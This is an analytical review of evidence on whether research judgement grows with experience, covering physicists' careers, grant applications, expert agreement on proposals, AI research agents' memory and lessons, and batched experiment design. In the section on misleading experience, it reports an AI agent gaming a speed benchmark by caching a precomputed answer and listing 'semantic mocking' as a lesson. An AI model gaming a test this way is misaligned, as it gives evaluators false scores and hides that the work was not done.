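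Luck varies so much between papers that a 56% rise could easily go unnoticed in one career of 50 papers, but not across hundreds of careers. If the range covers 95% of shuffled careers, a 56% rise would put about a third of the physicists outside it, and a 23% rise about a tenth. Only 4.9% were outside. This is strong evidence against the aircraft slope for Q, but hardly any evidence against an exponent of 0.06.

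Q reflects more than judgement. Sinatra says in *New study*, a Northeastern University news report on the research, "This is not a measure of the quality of a scientist", and adds that Q may also reflect institutions, location and gender. Citations measure attention from other scientists, whose standards may rise as the field advances. A physicist's Q might therefore stay constant while her judgement improved, if it improved only as fast as the field.

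Studying only scientists with long careers may also hide growth in judgement. All 2,887 physicists had published for at least 20 years, and Sinatra and colleagues found that scientists with more successful early papers were slightly more likely to stay in academia. Some will have stayed because of early luck, so their first papers overstate how good their judgement was at the time. The timing of the best paper was also random when they included every scientist in the data, but careers that end after three papers provide little evidence about how judgement develops over decades.

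The most serious objection is that better judgement may lead to more papers rather than better ones. A researcher who learns to produce a publishable result with half as many experiments can publish twice as often, with the same average impact. Her judgement would have doubled by TasteVal's measure, but her Q would not have changed. The yearly output of the highest-impact physicists did almost triple over their careers. Some of that increase probably came from larger groups and budgets, and publication records don't include the number of experiments behind each paper.

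### Learning from failed attempts

Learning may be easier to detect when people keep trying to do the same thing. In *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied 776,721 research grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and found similar patterns among grant applicants, start-up founders and terrorist groups.

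In the model, a grant application has many parts, such as the budget and the preliminary data, and each part has a quality score between 0 and 1. When a scientist prepares a new application, she finds the best version of each part from her last k attempts, with score x\*. She writes a new version with probability (1 − x\*)^α and otherwise reuses the best one, so a larger α makes reuse more likely. A new version takes one unit of time, and its score is random.

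If k = 0, she starts afresh each time and never improves. If she remembers every attempt, the time she needs for the nth application falls as

n^(−γ), with γ = α/(1 + α)

because more and more parts are good enough to keep. Her applications also get better, and Yin and colleagues identify this pattern with Wright's law.

A longer memory does not steepen the curve gradually. The exponent γ stays at zero until k exceeds 1/α. To see why, let g = 1 − x\* be the room for improvement in a part. The scientist forgets a good version only if she writes k new ones in a row, which has a probability of about g^(kα). The version therefore survives for something like g^(−kα) attempts. Since new versions have random scores, g is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average survival time is proportional to

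∫₀¹ g^(−kα) dg

This is finite if kα is less than 1 and infinite otherwise. A longer memory lets the scientist keep the best parts long enough to build on them, instead of losing them before she can assemble a good application.

If α is 0.6, for example, the threshold is 1.67, so a scientist who remembers only her last attempt stagnates. If she remembers two attempts, γ is 0.17. If she remembers three or more, γ is 0.375, so each doubling of attempts cuts the time per attempt by 23%.

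The data followed the same pattern. Among applicants who eventually won a grant, the gaps between failed applications shortened roughly as a power of the number of failures. Among those who never won one and had stopped applying, the gaps did not shorten in this way. Yin and colleagues also compared applicants from both groups who had failed at least five times. The two groups' first applications had scored about equally well, but only the eventual winners had improved by their second. A simple statistical model could distinguish eventual winners from eventual losers about 70% of the time using only the timing of their first three failures.

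These applicants seem to have learned something, but not necessarily research judgement. The scientist in the model, like Muth's random searcher, improves only by keeping the best of what she has found. Real applicants may also have learned what reviewers like. A scientist can become quicker and better at winning funding without having better ideas, so the finding is compatible with a constant Q.

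Survivorship affects this study too, because Yin and colleagues defined the groups by their eventual outcomes. Very few people fail many times and keep applying, so the later points on the curve come from a small and unusual group. The curve is also an average over individuals, and an average can follow a power law even if no individual's curve does.

### Recognising a good proposal

Researchers who cannot wait years for the results of their own projects may learn from more experienced colleagues instead. This works poorly if the colleagues disagree. To build TASTE, their benchmark of AI safety research proposals, Baig and colleagues had ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field score 135 AI-written proposals. When two researchers independently scored the same pair of proposals, they preferred the same one 53% of the time, barely more often than chance.

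The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the members of another pair, so agreement could not rise merely because partners had persuaded each other. Overall agreement fell slightly, to 49%. It rose only for judgements made with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and the 68% figure is based on only 65 comparisons. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which one proposal scored at least two points higher on a five-point scale. They estimated agreement on these at 77%, but much of the improvement came from discarding difficult cases.

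Low agreement does not mean that the researchers had no judgement. If one proposal really is better and each researcher identifies it with probability a, independently of the others, two researchers agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

If two researchers are equally accurate and their errors are independent, an agreement rate of 53% implies that each is right 62% of the time. A verdict with that accuracy provides only about 0.04 bits of information, so a student would need more than twenty of them to learn as much as from one reliable answer. If the researchers share biases, they are right less often than their agreement suggests.

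More experiments would settle only some of these disagreements. Baig and colleagues attributed 23% of them to different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and experiments can test these. Another 21% arose because researchers weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and no training run can show which weights are right. The study also cannot show whether judgement improves later in a career, because its ten participants had at most four years of experience.

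Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, compared people whose experience differed more. They reduced each of 120 recent management research articles to a short pitch that gave the research question and theory but no methods or results. They asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, to guess from the pitch which of four journal tiers had published the article. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

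| | Average individual accuracy | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Editors and board members | 36.2% | 41.6% |
| Doctoral and postdoctoral researchers | 31.7% | 40.8% |

The editors did slightly better individually, but each rated only eight pitches, so the difference could be due to chance. Career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict their accuracy. They agreed on the exact tier barely more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.047, where 1 is perfect agreement), although they shared a rough sense of which pitches were better.

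A journal's tier is an imperfect measure of an idea's quality, because publication also depends on the methods, the results and luck in review. Even a perfect judge of ideas would therefore get many tiers wrong. But the pitches contained information that the editors missed. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on 4,479 other pitches labelled with their tiers, and it reached 59.2%. This fits Kahneman and Klein's account, because the model had thousands of examples with clear answers, while an editor's feedback is slower and less consistent. The model may also have applied what it learned more consistently than people do, which Kahneman and Klein consider a major advantage of statistical formulas over human judges.

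The model learned to predict journals' choices from records of what they had published, without running an experiment. Such predictions were less accurate with older training data. A larger model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the same pitches, while an identical model trained on recent articles scored 58.3%. The older training set gave about a third less improvement over guessing, though it was also about a quarter smaller.

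## Whether AI research agents learn from their own experiments

Experimenters can erase an AI agent's memory of its past experiments, which they can't do with a human scientist, and run it again on the same task with the same model and budget to see how much worse it performs. They can also test whether the agent's experience helps on a different task, which matters more for research judgement. An agent that has found the best batch size for one training script has learned a fact about that script. A claim about general judgement requires evidence that experience on one problem improves the agent's choice of experiments on another.

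### Where an agent keeps its experience

An agent can keep experience in its working context, in written notes or in the model's weights. The working context is the text the model reads before each step, including the code and results of recent experiments. Notes are files the agent writes for later use, such as logs, lessons and reusable code, and in many systems they are called skills. Weights are numbers inside the model that are set during training, and they change only if the model is trained further.

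| Place | What it preserves | When the run ends | When a new model replaces the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working context | Recent experiments in full, up to a length limit | Disappears unless someone saves the session | The new model can read a saved session |
| Notes and skill files | Whatever the agent wrote down | Remain | The new model can read them, but may use them less well |
| Weights | Skills and habits, with few details of individual experiments | Remain | Disappear, unless the developer trains the new model on the same experience |

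An agent's context fills up quickly. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent whose basic version had a limit of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), enough for only about six past attempts in full.

Notes last longer, and they can hold working tools as well as advice. The agent in *Mem2Evolve* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores both. It averaged 70.2 points on benchmarks for tasks such as question answering and web shopping, compared with 58.4 for the best rival that learned from experience with a fixed set of tools and 63.8 for the best that created tools without using experience. The systems also differed in other ways, and none of the benchmarks involved research.

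The lessons one model records may be of little use to another. *Beyond Final Scores* reports a test of GLM-5.2 and LongCat-2.0 with each other's lessons on 19 new tasks, scored from 0 to 1. GLM-5.2's score rose by 0.040 with its own lessons but fell by 0.012 with LongCat-2.0's. LongCat-2.0's score fell by 0.021 with its own lessons and by 0.049 with those of GLM-5.2, the stronger model. A laboratory that gives an old model's lessons to its successor could therefore lose much of their value, although successive models from the same developer may be more alike than these two.

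The main studies of whether research agents learn from experience, all from 2026, leave the model's weights unchanged. Their results therefore show what agents learn through context and notes. Training could put the results of thousands of past runs into the weights, so an agent that trained on its own experiments might do better.

### Learning within one task

*Beyond Final Scores* measures learning within a task by comparing an agent that keeps its history with one that loses it. Seven models worked on tasks such as training small models, speeding up software and writing GPU code. Each task started from a working but poor solution, and a program scored every later version. About halfway through a run, the experimenters split it in two. One agent carried on as before, while the other started from the same code without the earlier conversation, notes or code comments. The experimenters compared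 only the next version each agent submitted, because with more time the second agent could have relearned what it had lost.

Six of the seven models scored higher on average across 32 tasks when they had their experience. Their gains ranged from 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. Kimi K2.7 Code gained on 17 tasks and lost on 10, but its average was 0.013 lower because a few of its unfinished versions scored zero.

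In the cases the paper describes, the useful memories were specific to the task. While speeding up a sorting program, GPT-5.5 had found that one standard method scored poorly and had moved on. Without its memory, it went straight back to that method. LongCat-2.0 had already found good settings for fine-tuning a model, and without its memory it repeated the search and chose worse ones. Such memories save compute but would not help on an unrelated problem.

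Tam and colleagues compared different ways of keeping experience. Their agent made 100 attempts at each of ten machine-learning competitions and 50 attempts at each of 50 GPU-programming problems, using three OpenAI models in turn. The basic version saw its latest attempts in full and could look up short lessons that it had written after earlier ones. Tam and colleagues then changed one part of its memory at a time:

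| Change | How it works | Average change in final result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding | Keeps a short digest of every attempt, which the agent can expand into the full record | +8.6% |
| Compaction | Combines older attempts into one running summary | +0.3% |
| Deletion | Removes lessons that the agent has not used for five attempts | +4.1% |
| Promotion | Turns successful lessons into rules that the agent sees every time | +3.0% |
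| Merging | Combines similar lessons | +2.2% |

Folding did best for every model on both benchmarks. It gave the agent access to an average of 42 past attempts instead of six, while using about a third less text. Compaction used as little text as folding but barely improved results, so folding's benefit seems to come from keeping individual experiments distinct rather than from shortening the prompt.

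After the first tenth of a run, 12.0% of attempts with folding set a new record, compared with 10.2% in the basic version. Independent random draws would set records on about 2% of those attempts in a run of 100 attempts, and 5% in a run of 50. The agents therefore did better than blind search, but a program that made small random changes to its best solution might do so too. The gap between 12.0% and 10.2% is better evidence of learning, because the two versions differed only in how they kept their past attempts. Tam and colleagues emptied the library of lessons before each task, so their results don't show whether the lessons would help on other tasks.

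### Carrying experience to a new task

*Beyond Final Scores* also tests learning across tasks. Each model wrote a file of lessons from its best run on one task, then used the file on other tasks of the same broad type. The 19 new tasks spanned four types. The models attempted each new task three times with the lessons and three times without.

| Model | Change in average score | Change in best of three attempts |
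|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.093 | +0.071 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.063 | +0.022 |
| GLM-5.2 | +0.040 | +0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.001 | +0.038 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.017 | +0.003 |
| LongCat-2.0 | −0.021 | −0.046 |

The seventh model, Kimi K2.7 Code, improved on average, but its best attempts did not. LongCat-2.0 gained more than any other model from experience within a task, but its lessons made it slightly worse on new tasks. A large gain within a task is therefore a poor guide to what an agent can carry over to other tasks.

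DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores improved with lessons mainly because it failed less often. Without lessons, 13 of its 57 attempts scored zero, and with them none did. An average score of 0.41 on those 13 attempts would be enough to account for the whole gain. Its lessons focused on checking constraints, verifying results and undoing changes that made things worse. These are good research habits, but they don't require skill at choosing what to try.

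One lesson in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's notes concerned judgement. The agent advised measuring the noise in a test before relying on it, which is also how TasteVal's strongest human experts began. The advice came from a task in which the agent selected training data to make a small model better at following instructions. An early selection scored 0.52 on a 50-question test, against 0.48 for the untrained model, and the agent spent the next six rounds trying to beat that score. The test's standard error was 0.07, so the gain was probably noise. On the full test of 541 questions, none of the agent's selections beat the untrained model. When the agent used these notes in a task about serving a language model online, its average score rose by 0.26, although other advice in them may have helped more.

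Models did better with a short file of lessons than with the full record of the earlier task. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 gained 0.035 on average from their lessons, but lost 0.007 when they could browse the entire old working folder. Tam and colleagues found that access to the details of past attempts did help when those attempts were at the same task. The two results are consistent if most details apply only to the problem that produced them.

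Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave agents sequences of three to five related tasks, such as forecasting electricity use or finding the equation behind a set of measurements. Each task lasted 30 minutes. One version of each agent kept its conversation and files from task to task, while another started every task from scratch. Leaving out the first task in each sequence, five agents did 32 tasks each. Qin and colleagues scored the solutions from 0 to 100 on data that the agents never saw. To measure speed, they averaged the best score so far over the 30 minutes, counting it as zero until the first valid solution. The table shows how much higher each agent scored with its experience than without it:

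| Agent | First solution | Average over the 30 minutes | Final solution | Tasks with a better final solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 | 67% |
| Kimi K3 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 | 34% |

All five agents found good solutions sooner with experience, but the same agents without it nearly caught up by the end. The average lead from experience was 24.0 points a quarter of the way through a task, 15.7 at the halfway point, 6.5 after three quarters and 1.2 at the end.

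Most of the early lead came from starting faster. Kimi K3 reached its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner with experience. Its solutions typically scored about 73, so the earlier start alone would add 9.2/30 × 73, or 22 points, to its average, which accounts for its entire gain. After Qin and colleagues subtracted both the time to the first solution and that solution's score, no agent had an advantage from experience. GPT-5.4 improved on its first solution by 5.3 points when it started from scratch and by only 1.1 points with experience. A better first solution leaves less room to improve, which explains part of the difference. Still, better judgement should have led to better follow-up experiments, and these results show no sign of that.

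Sonnet 4.6 is the only agent whose final solutions clearly improved, and 87% of its gain came from two of the nine groups of tasks. The average gain across the other seven was 1.2 points. Most comparisons also use only a single pair of runs. When Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6 Sol, its gain in speed varied by up to 7.1 points, more than the gain itself.

An agent that keeps its whole session can reuse its earlier code as well as the lessons it learned. To isolate the lessons, Qin and colleagues started each task in a fresh session and gave the agent only summary cards about earlier experiments. They compared relevant cards, from the same sequence of energy-forecasting tasks, with cards from unrelated tasks and with no cards. The unrelated cards are close to the control that an experience curve for judgement would need. Compared with no cards, the relevant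 cards raised Sonnet 4.6's final scores by 14.7 points and GPT-5.4's by 5.0, while the unrelated cards raised them by 14.9 and 4.8. For Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the relevant cards made almost no difference.

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 therefore did not gain from specific knowledge of the earlier problems. They may have gained from general habits, since at least some of the unrelated cards also came from forecasting tasks. Such habits would count as judgement, but each agent had only four tasks, so chance could also explain much of the effect.

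### Self-improvement over long runs

Half an hour may be too short for better judgement to show. *EverMine* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) followed 18 agents for an average of about 30 hours each. The agents searched for trading signals in cryptocurrency prices, which isn't AI research but involves the same cycle of proposing, testing and interpreting. Each agent built a portfolio of up to 30 signals. *EverMine* measured a portfolio's quality by the correlation between its combined signal and price changes over the next ten minutes.

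Every agent kept a full history of its work. Half of them could also write and revise their own skills, tools and research rules, while the others kept the skills they had started with. Six agents of each kind ran on Qwen3.8-27B and three on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. With Qwen, the final correlation averaged 0.0616 for agents that wrote their own skills and 0.0609 for those that didn't. With DeepSeek, the figures were 0.0681 and 0.0682. On later price data, which the agents had not seen, those that wrote their own skills did slightly worse with both models. All four confidence intervals for the differences included zero.

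Li and colleagues then ran a more direct test with the six Qwen agents that wrote skills. They returned to two points in each agent's run, after 25% and 75% of the budget, and started four new runs from each point. All four had the same history and portfolio, but two had the skills the agent had accumulated by then and two had only the initial skills.

After the 25% point, the correlation rose by 0.0016 with the accumulated skills and 0.0020 with the initial ones. The interval for the difference runs from −0.0011 to +0.0001, so the accumulated skills are unlikely to have increased later progress by more than about 6%. After the 75% point, the correlation rose by 0.00054 with the accumulated skills and 0.00050 with the initial ones, but the interval for the difference is so wide that the accumulated skills could have doubled later progress or eliminated it.

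These results are weaker evidence against learning than they seem, because the agents without accumulated skills could still read their full history. The test shows only that written rules added little to the record the agent had drawn them from. Rules may also go out of date quickly in this task. A signal is valuable only if the portfolio doesn't already contain its information, so each success changes what is worth looking for next.

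### Experience that misleads

Experience with one task can make an agent worse at the next, which machine-learning researchers call negative transfer. In Qin and colleagues' study, Sonnet 4.6's final solution was no better with experience than without it on a third of tasks, and Opus 5's was no better on two thirds. If experience had no effect, the final solution would still be no better on about half of tasks by chance, so these rates alone don't show that experience did harm.

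Opus 5 began one task by launching a large set of training runs and ran out of time before it had anything to submit. It then wrote itself a rule to submit something valid within about three minutes. On a later task it followed the rule, trained a model on a small part of the data and made only two valid attempts. It scored 0.978, while an agent that started from scratch made eight valid attempts and scored 0.998. Competition for the computer's resources may also have slowed Opus 5 down. The rule was sensible, but Opus 5 became too cautious once it had a valid result.

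Detailed notes can narrow a search too early. On another task, Sonnet 4.6 had cards that described a nearly identical dataset and named the best model found for it. It reached a valid solution in 9 minutes, compared with 21 minutes with cards from unrelated tasks. But it stayed with the recommended type of model and ended with a higher error, 0.588 compared with 0.543.

Notes can also become too general. In one run that Tam and colleagues describe, the agent recorded exactly which line of code needed another closing bracket. After merging that note with others, it kept only general advice about balancing brackets. The same error returned on the 79th attempt. On the 80th, the agent read the merged note, left the faulty line unchanged and failed again.

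An agent's mistaken belief that a method doesn't work is especially hard to correct, because the agent may never test the method again. If it wrongly believed the method was good, it would use it and find out. In a cryptography task in *Beyond Final Scores*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried the stronger of two algorithms once, measured it as slow and gave it up. The version of the agent without that memory tried the algorithm again, implemented it properly and overtook the version that remembered.

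Li and colleagues measured how much such rejections hurt the portfolio by later testing signals that an agent had screened out. In two batches, the agent had rejected 11 of 12 candidates for falling short of thresholds it had set itself. Four of the 11 would have improved the portfolio if added alone. But the one signal it accepted was better than any it had rejected from the same batch, and adding all the rejected signals in turn would have slightly lowered the portfolio's quality in both batches.

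Experience can raise an agent's score while making its research worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro listed "semantic mocking" among its transferable lessons. On a task to speed up a hash function, it computed the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored copy during the timed test. Its best score on that task rose by 0.62, although the function was no faster. Averaged over 19 tasks, that rise added 0.033 to the change in Gemini's best scores, which was +0.003 and would otherwise have been −0.030.

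The formula J = J₁·n^b cannot represent negative transfer when b is positive, because judgement then always rises with the number of experiments. Effective experience could represent it only if some experiments had negative weights.

### Whether the results follow a curve

None of these studies measures judgement after enough different amounts of experience to fit an exponent. *Beyond Final Scores* compares agents that have no lessons with agents that have lessons from one earlier task. Qin and colleagues come closer with an additional test of GPT-5.4, which did the same weather-forecasting task after two, four or six others. The table gives its lead over a fresh run in points:

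| Earlier tasks | First solution | Average over the time allowed | Final solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3.6 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| 4 | +5.5 | −3.6 | −0.1 |
| 6 | +5.3 | −31.4 | −0.3 |

The lead in the first solution grows between two and four tasks and then stops growing, which could be a plateau. The final solution shows no benefit at any point. With only one run at each of the three points, random variation could produce either pattern.

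Qin and colleagues tested five agents on tasks that used the same dataset with different targets. Four of the agents had a larger lead in speed on every later task than on the first. This suggests that the agents accumulated experience, but they may have become familiar with the dataset rather than improved their judgement.

Li and colleagues report the quality of the portfolio at several stages of a run. The table gives the average correlation multiplied by 1,000:

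| Model and skills | 20% of budget | 50% | 80% | End of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, initial skills | 60.1 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 60.9 |
| Qwen, self-written skills | 59.0 | 60.4 | 61.5 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek, initial skills | 63.2 | 64.3 | 66.2 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek, self-written skills | 62.2 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 68.1 |

The Qwen agents seem to approach a plateau. The DeepSeek agents with self-written skills improved more after the 80% point than between 20% and 80%, which fits neither a plateau nor a smooth power law. This result is an average of only three runs, so one late discovery could account for most of the improvement after 80%. A power law through the points at 20% and 80% would have an exponent between 0.01 and 0.03, depending on the group. But that exponent would describe the portfolio, which can improve through search even if the agents learn nothing.

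Progress also slowed for Tam and colleagues' agents. On the GPU problems, their programs became 65% faster in the first half of a run and another 7% faster in the second. The first half contains about 4.6 doublings in the number of attempts if it starts from the first attempt, so the average gain was 11% per doubling. The second half, from 25 to 50 attempts, is one doubling, so a power law based on the first half would predict a gain of 11% rather than 7%. However, two intervals are too few to distinguish a gradual levelling off from noise.

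The experiments may also be too short to reveal a shallow experience curve. Suppose, as before, that a model's training is worth 1,000 of its own experiments and that judgement grows with the aircraft exponent of 0.32. The agents in Qin and colleagues' study made about five valid attempts per task, so an agent on its fifth task had already made about 20. Its judgement would have improved by only 0.6%, far too little to detect. To double its judgement, it would need about 7,700 experiments, or roughly 1,500 tasks of this size.

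## Why experiments in sequence can teach more than experiments at once

If an agent needs 7,700 experiments to double its judgement, a thousand copies could run them in eight rounds. But the more each result would have changed the choice of the next experiment, the less the copies would learn compared with one agent running the experiments in sequence. How much results affect that choice varies by problem, from not at all to completely.

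### Finding a threshold

Suppose one of the last 1,024 changes to a laboratory's training code introduced a bug, and every model trained since has scored badly. To test a change, an engineer trains a small model with the code from just after that change. A bad score means the bug was already there, and a good score means it came later.

If she runs one test at a time, she tests the middle of the remaining range and halves it each time. Since 2^10 = 1,024, she needs ten tests. If she runs w tests at once, she can space them evenly and cut the range into w + 1 parts, and the results show which part contains the bug. After r rounds she has found it if

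(w + 1)^r = 1,024

| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Information per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 0.67 bits |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 0.16 bits |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 | 0.01 bits |

Nearly all of the 1,023 parallel tests are redundant. If the code was still good after change 600, it was also good after each of changes 1 to 599, so testing it at those points adds no information.

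The engineer learns r·log₂(w + 1) bits. Doubling the number of rounds doubles what she learns, however many tests each round has. Doubling the number of tests per round adds 58% if she starts from one, 20% from 31 and only 10% from 1,023. But two rounds are enough to avoid most of the extra tests. If each test takes a day, waiting one extra day for a second round cuts the number of tests from 1,023 to 62, while waiting another eight days cuts it only to 10.

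### A plan that results cannot improve

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a new optimiser, a longer warm-up and a different mix of data each affect a model's score. She trains eight models, one for each combination of these changes to the training script. Statisticians call this a factorial design. To estimate the effect of a change, she compares the average score of the four models that have it with the average of the four that don't. If the effects add together and a single score has a standard error of 1 point, each estimate has a standard error of √(1/4 + 1/4), or 0.71 points. Testing the changes one at a time against the original script would take 16 runs to reach the same precision.

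Her estimates are the same whether she starts all eight runs together or one a week. Even after seven results, she has no reason to change the eighth run, because she needs it whatever the others showed.

The same is true of any linear model with normally distributed noise. *Risk-Aware Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) gives the uncertainty that remains after a set of experiments as

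(Σ⁻¹ + AᵀΓ⁻¹A)⁻¹

where Σ is the uncertainty beforehand, A describes the experiments and Γ is the noise. The results do not appear in the formula. They affect what the researcher concludes, but not how certain she is, so they cannot tell her which experiment would reduce her uncertainty most. According to *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022), someone who chooses the best next experiment one at a time in such a model will eventually arrive at the same design as someone who plans the whole batch in advance.

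*Approximation of Functions* (2026) reports a limit on how much adapting helps when estimating an unknown function from a limited number of measurements. For a large class of linear problems, choosing each measurement based on the earlier ones at most halves the worst-case error. This limit can fail if the method can choose measurements at random. *Uniform approximation of vectors using adaptive randomized information* (2024) constructs linear problems in which the advantage of adapting then keeps growing with the number of measurements.

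Few research problems are this simple. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) explains that earlier results do affect which experiment the researcher should run next if she also has to learn how quickly scores change as she varies a setting. Earlier results also matter if she only wants the best script, not the exact effect of each change. Once a few runs had shown that the new optimiser lowered her score by ten points, she would drop it and use the remaining runs to compare the other options.

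### Whether parallel experiments are always worse

Sourbut holds that k experiments in parallel are strictly worse than k in series. For an ideal researcher, parallel experiments can't be better, because she can always run them in series, ignore the results and follow the parallel plan. But "strictly" is too strong, because the two are equally good in a factorial design and in random search.

Real researchers may even do worse running experiments in sequence than at once, because they make bad decisions in response to some results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro abandoned the better of two algorithms after measuring one slow implementation of it. If it had committed in advance to several separate attempts at each algorithm, one poor implementation would have done less harm.

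Sourbut's comparison also holds the number of experiments fixed, but not the time they take. If each experiment takes a week, running 50 one after another takes about a year. A laboratory that runs all 50 at once finishes in a week and has the rest of the year for further rounds. The practical question is how much it loses by using a few large rounds instead of many small ones.

### How many rounds are enough

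Statisticians have studied this question through the multi-armed bandit problem. Someone must divide n trials among several options without knowing the average payoff of any of them. Her regret is the total payoff she loses compared with choosing the best option every time. In the batched version, she runs the trials in rounds and sees results only at the end of each round.

Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, analysed the case of two options, with clinical trials in mind. With R rounds, the lowest regret she can guarantee, whatever the difference between the options, grows roughly as

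n^(1/(2 − 2^(1−R)))

The table applies this to a million trials, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

| Rounds | Exponent of n | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 | 1/2 | 1,000 |

A researcher running n trials needs only about log₂(ln n) rounds to do nearly as well as if they chose each trial after seeing all the earlier results. That is about four rounds for a million trials and five for a trillion.

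But the rounds have to be the right size. With three rounds, the first should end after about 2,700 trials and the second after about 139,000. If one option is much better, she can tell after the short first round, and if the difference is small, using the worse option for longer does little harm. With three equal rounds, she would give the worse option about 167,000 trials in the first round alone, even if a hundred would have been enough to rule it out.

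In simulations with normally distributed payoffs and 10,000 to 40,000 trials, Perchet and colleagues' five-round schedule had lower regret than UCB2, a standard algorithm that used about 50 rounds. UCB2 did better in many of the other simulations, but waiting for that many rounds can be impractical. For a medical study that takes six months to produce each result, Perchet and colleagues calculate that their schedule would take a year and a half, while UCB2 could take as long as 28 years.

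Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the analysis to any number of options. They proved that deciding the size of each round as results come in is essentially no better than following the best fixed schedule. In their simulations with three options and 50,000 trials, four rounds were enough to come close to the performance of an algorithm that received every result immediately. Achieving nearly the lowest possible regret at every size of difference between the options, not just the worst one, takes on the order of ln n rounds for n trials, or about 14 rounds for a million trials.

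Regret is an odd measure for research, since a run that scores poorly is still useful if the laboratory learns something from it. *Optimal Batched Best Arm Identification* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies the more relevant problem of finding the best option with as few trials as possible. Its method first estimates every option roughly, then uses the estimates to decide how many trials each one needs. When the researcher demands near-certainty, three rounds on average are enough to match the best fully sequential method. At ordinary levels of confidence, each halving of the gap between the two best options adds roughly one round.

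These results are encouraging for parallel research, but they assume a fixed list of options. In research, experiments often suggest options that nobody had listed. For example, a laboratory that found a bug in its data might design a new filter that it would never otherwise have thought to test. Running more trials of the original options in parallel would not test that filter, so research probably needs more rounds than a bandit problem does.

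### Learners who rarely share results

Copies of an AI model can each learn from their own experiments immediately, even if they seldom exchange results. In *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Hillel, Karnin and colleagues (2013) showed that k such learners who communicate only once, at the end, can find the best option about √k times as fast as a single learner. They also proved that in general no method can do better under this restriction. A thousand copies would be about 32 times as fast as one.

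Dividing the options equally among the learners does not achieve this, because the learner with the two closest options may face almost as hard a problem as a single learner with the full list. In Hillel and colleagues' method, each learner instead takes a random subset of about 1/√k of the options. It spends half its trials finding the best option in its subset and the other half measuring that option more precisely. The best option overall is in many of the subsets, so many learners independently nominate it. The group then picks the option with the highest average payoff among those with enough nominations.

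More frequent sharing helps a great deal. *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction* (Tao, Zhang and Zhou, 2019) showed that with m exchanges of results, k learners can be about k^(m/(m+1)) times as fast as one, again ignoring logarithmic factors. A thousand copies would be 100 times as fast with two exchanges and 178 times as fast with three. Getting close to 1,000 times as fast takes about ln k exchanges, which is about seven for a thousand copies.

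Learners who rarely share results do worse mostly because they keep testing options that a better-informed group would have dropped early. If all the inferior options are equally close to the best one, there is little to drop, so every learner can sample all the options evenly and pool the results at the end with almost no loss.

### When waiting is expensive

The bandit results take the number of rounds as given. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, worked out how many rounds are worth waiting for. In their model, an engineer has N candidate designs, exactly one of which is right, and a test shows whether a candidate is the right one. She pays for each test and also for the delay in each round. If all candidates are equally likely and a test costs ρ times as much as a round of delay, she should plan for about

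√(2Nρ + 1/4) − 1/2

rounds, and stop when she finds the right design. Suppose she has 100 candidates and a round of delay costs as much as ten tests, so ρ is 0.1. The formula gives four rounds, and the best sizes are 40, 30, 20 and 10 tests.

| Plan | Expected tests | Expected rounds | Expected cost, in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 100 | 1 | 110 |
| Four rounds | 65 | 2 | 85 |
| One at a time | 50.5 | 50.5 | 555.5 |

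The rounds get smaller here because an early success saves the engineer all the later delays, whereas in the bandit problem they get larger. Testing every candidate at once is best when one round of delay costs at least as much as all the tests. Testing them one at a time is best only when a single test costs more than about 50 rounds of delay.

Running experiments in sequence saves at most half of the tests in this model, compared with 99% in the search for the bug. The saving depends on how much each result reveals about the remaining experiments. A failed design rules out only itself, while a test in the middle of the code's history rules out half of the remaining changes. An AI laboratory therefore loses little by running its experiments in parallel if they mostly test separate ideas that work or don't, but it probably loses much more if they are steps towards understanding why something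 happens.

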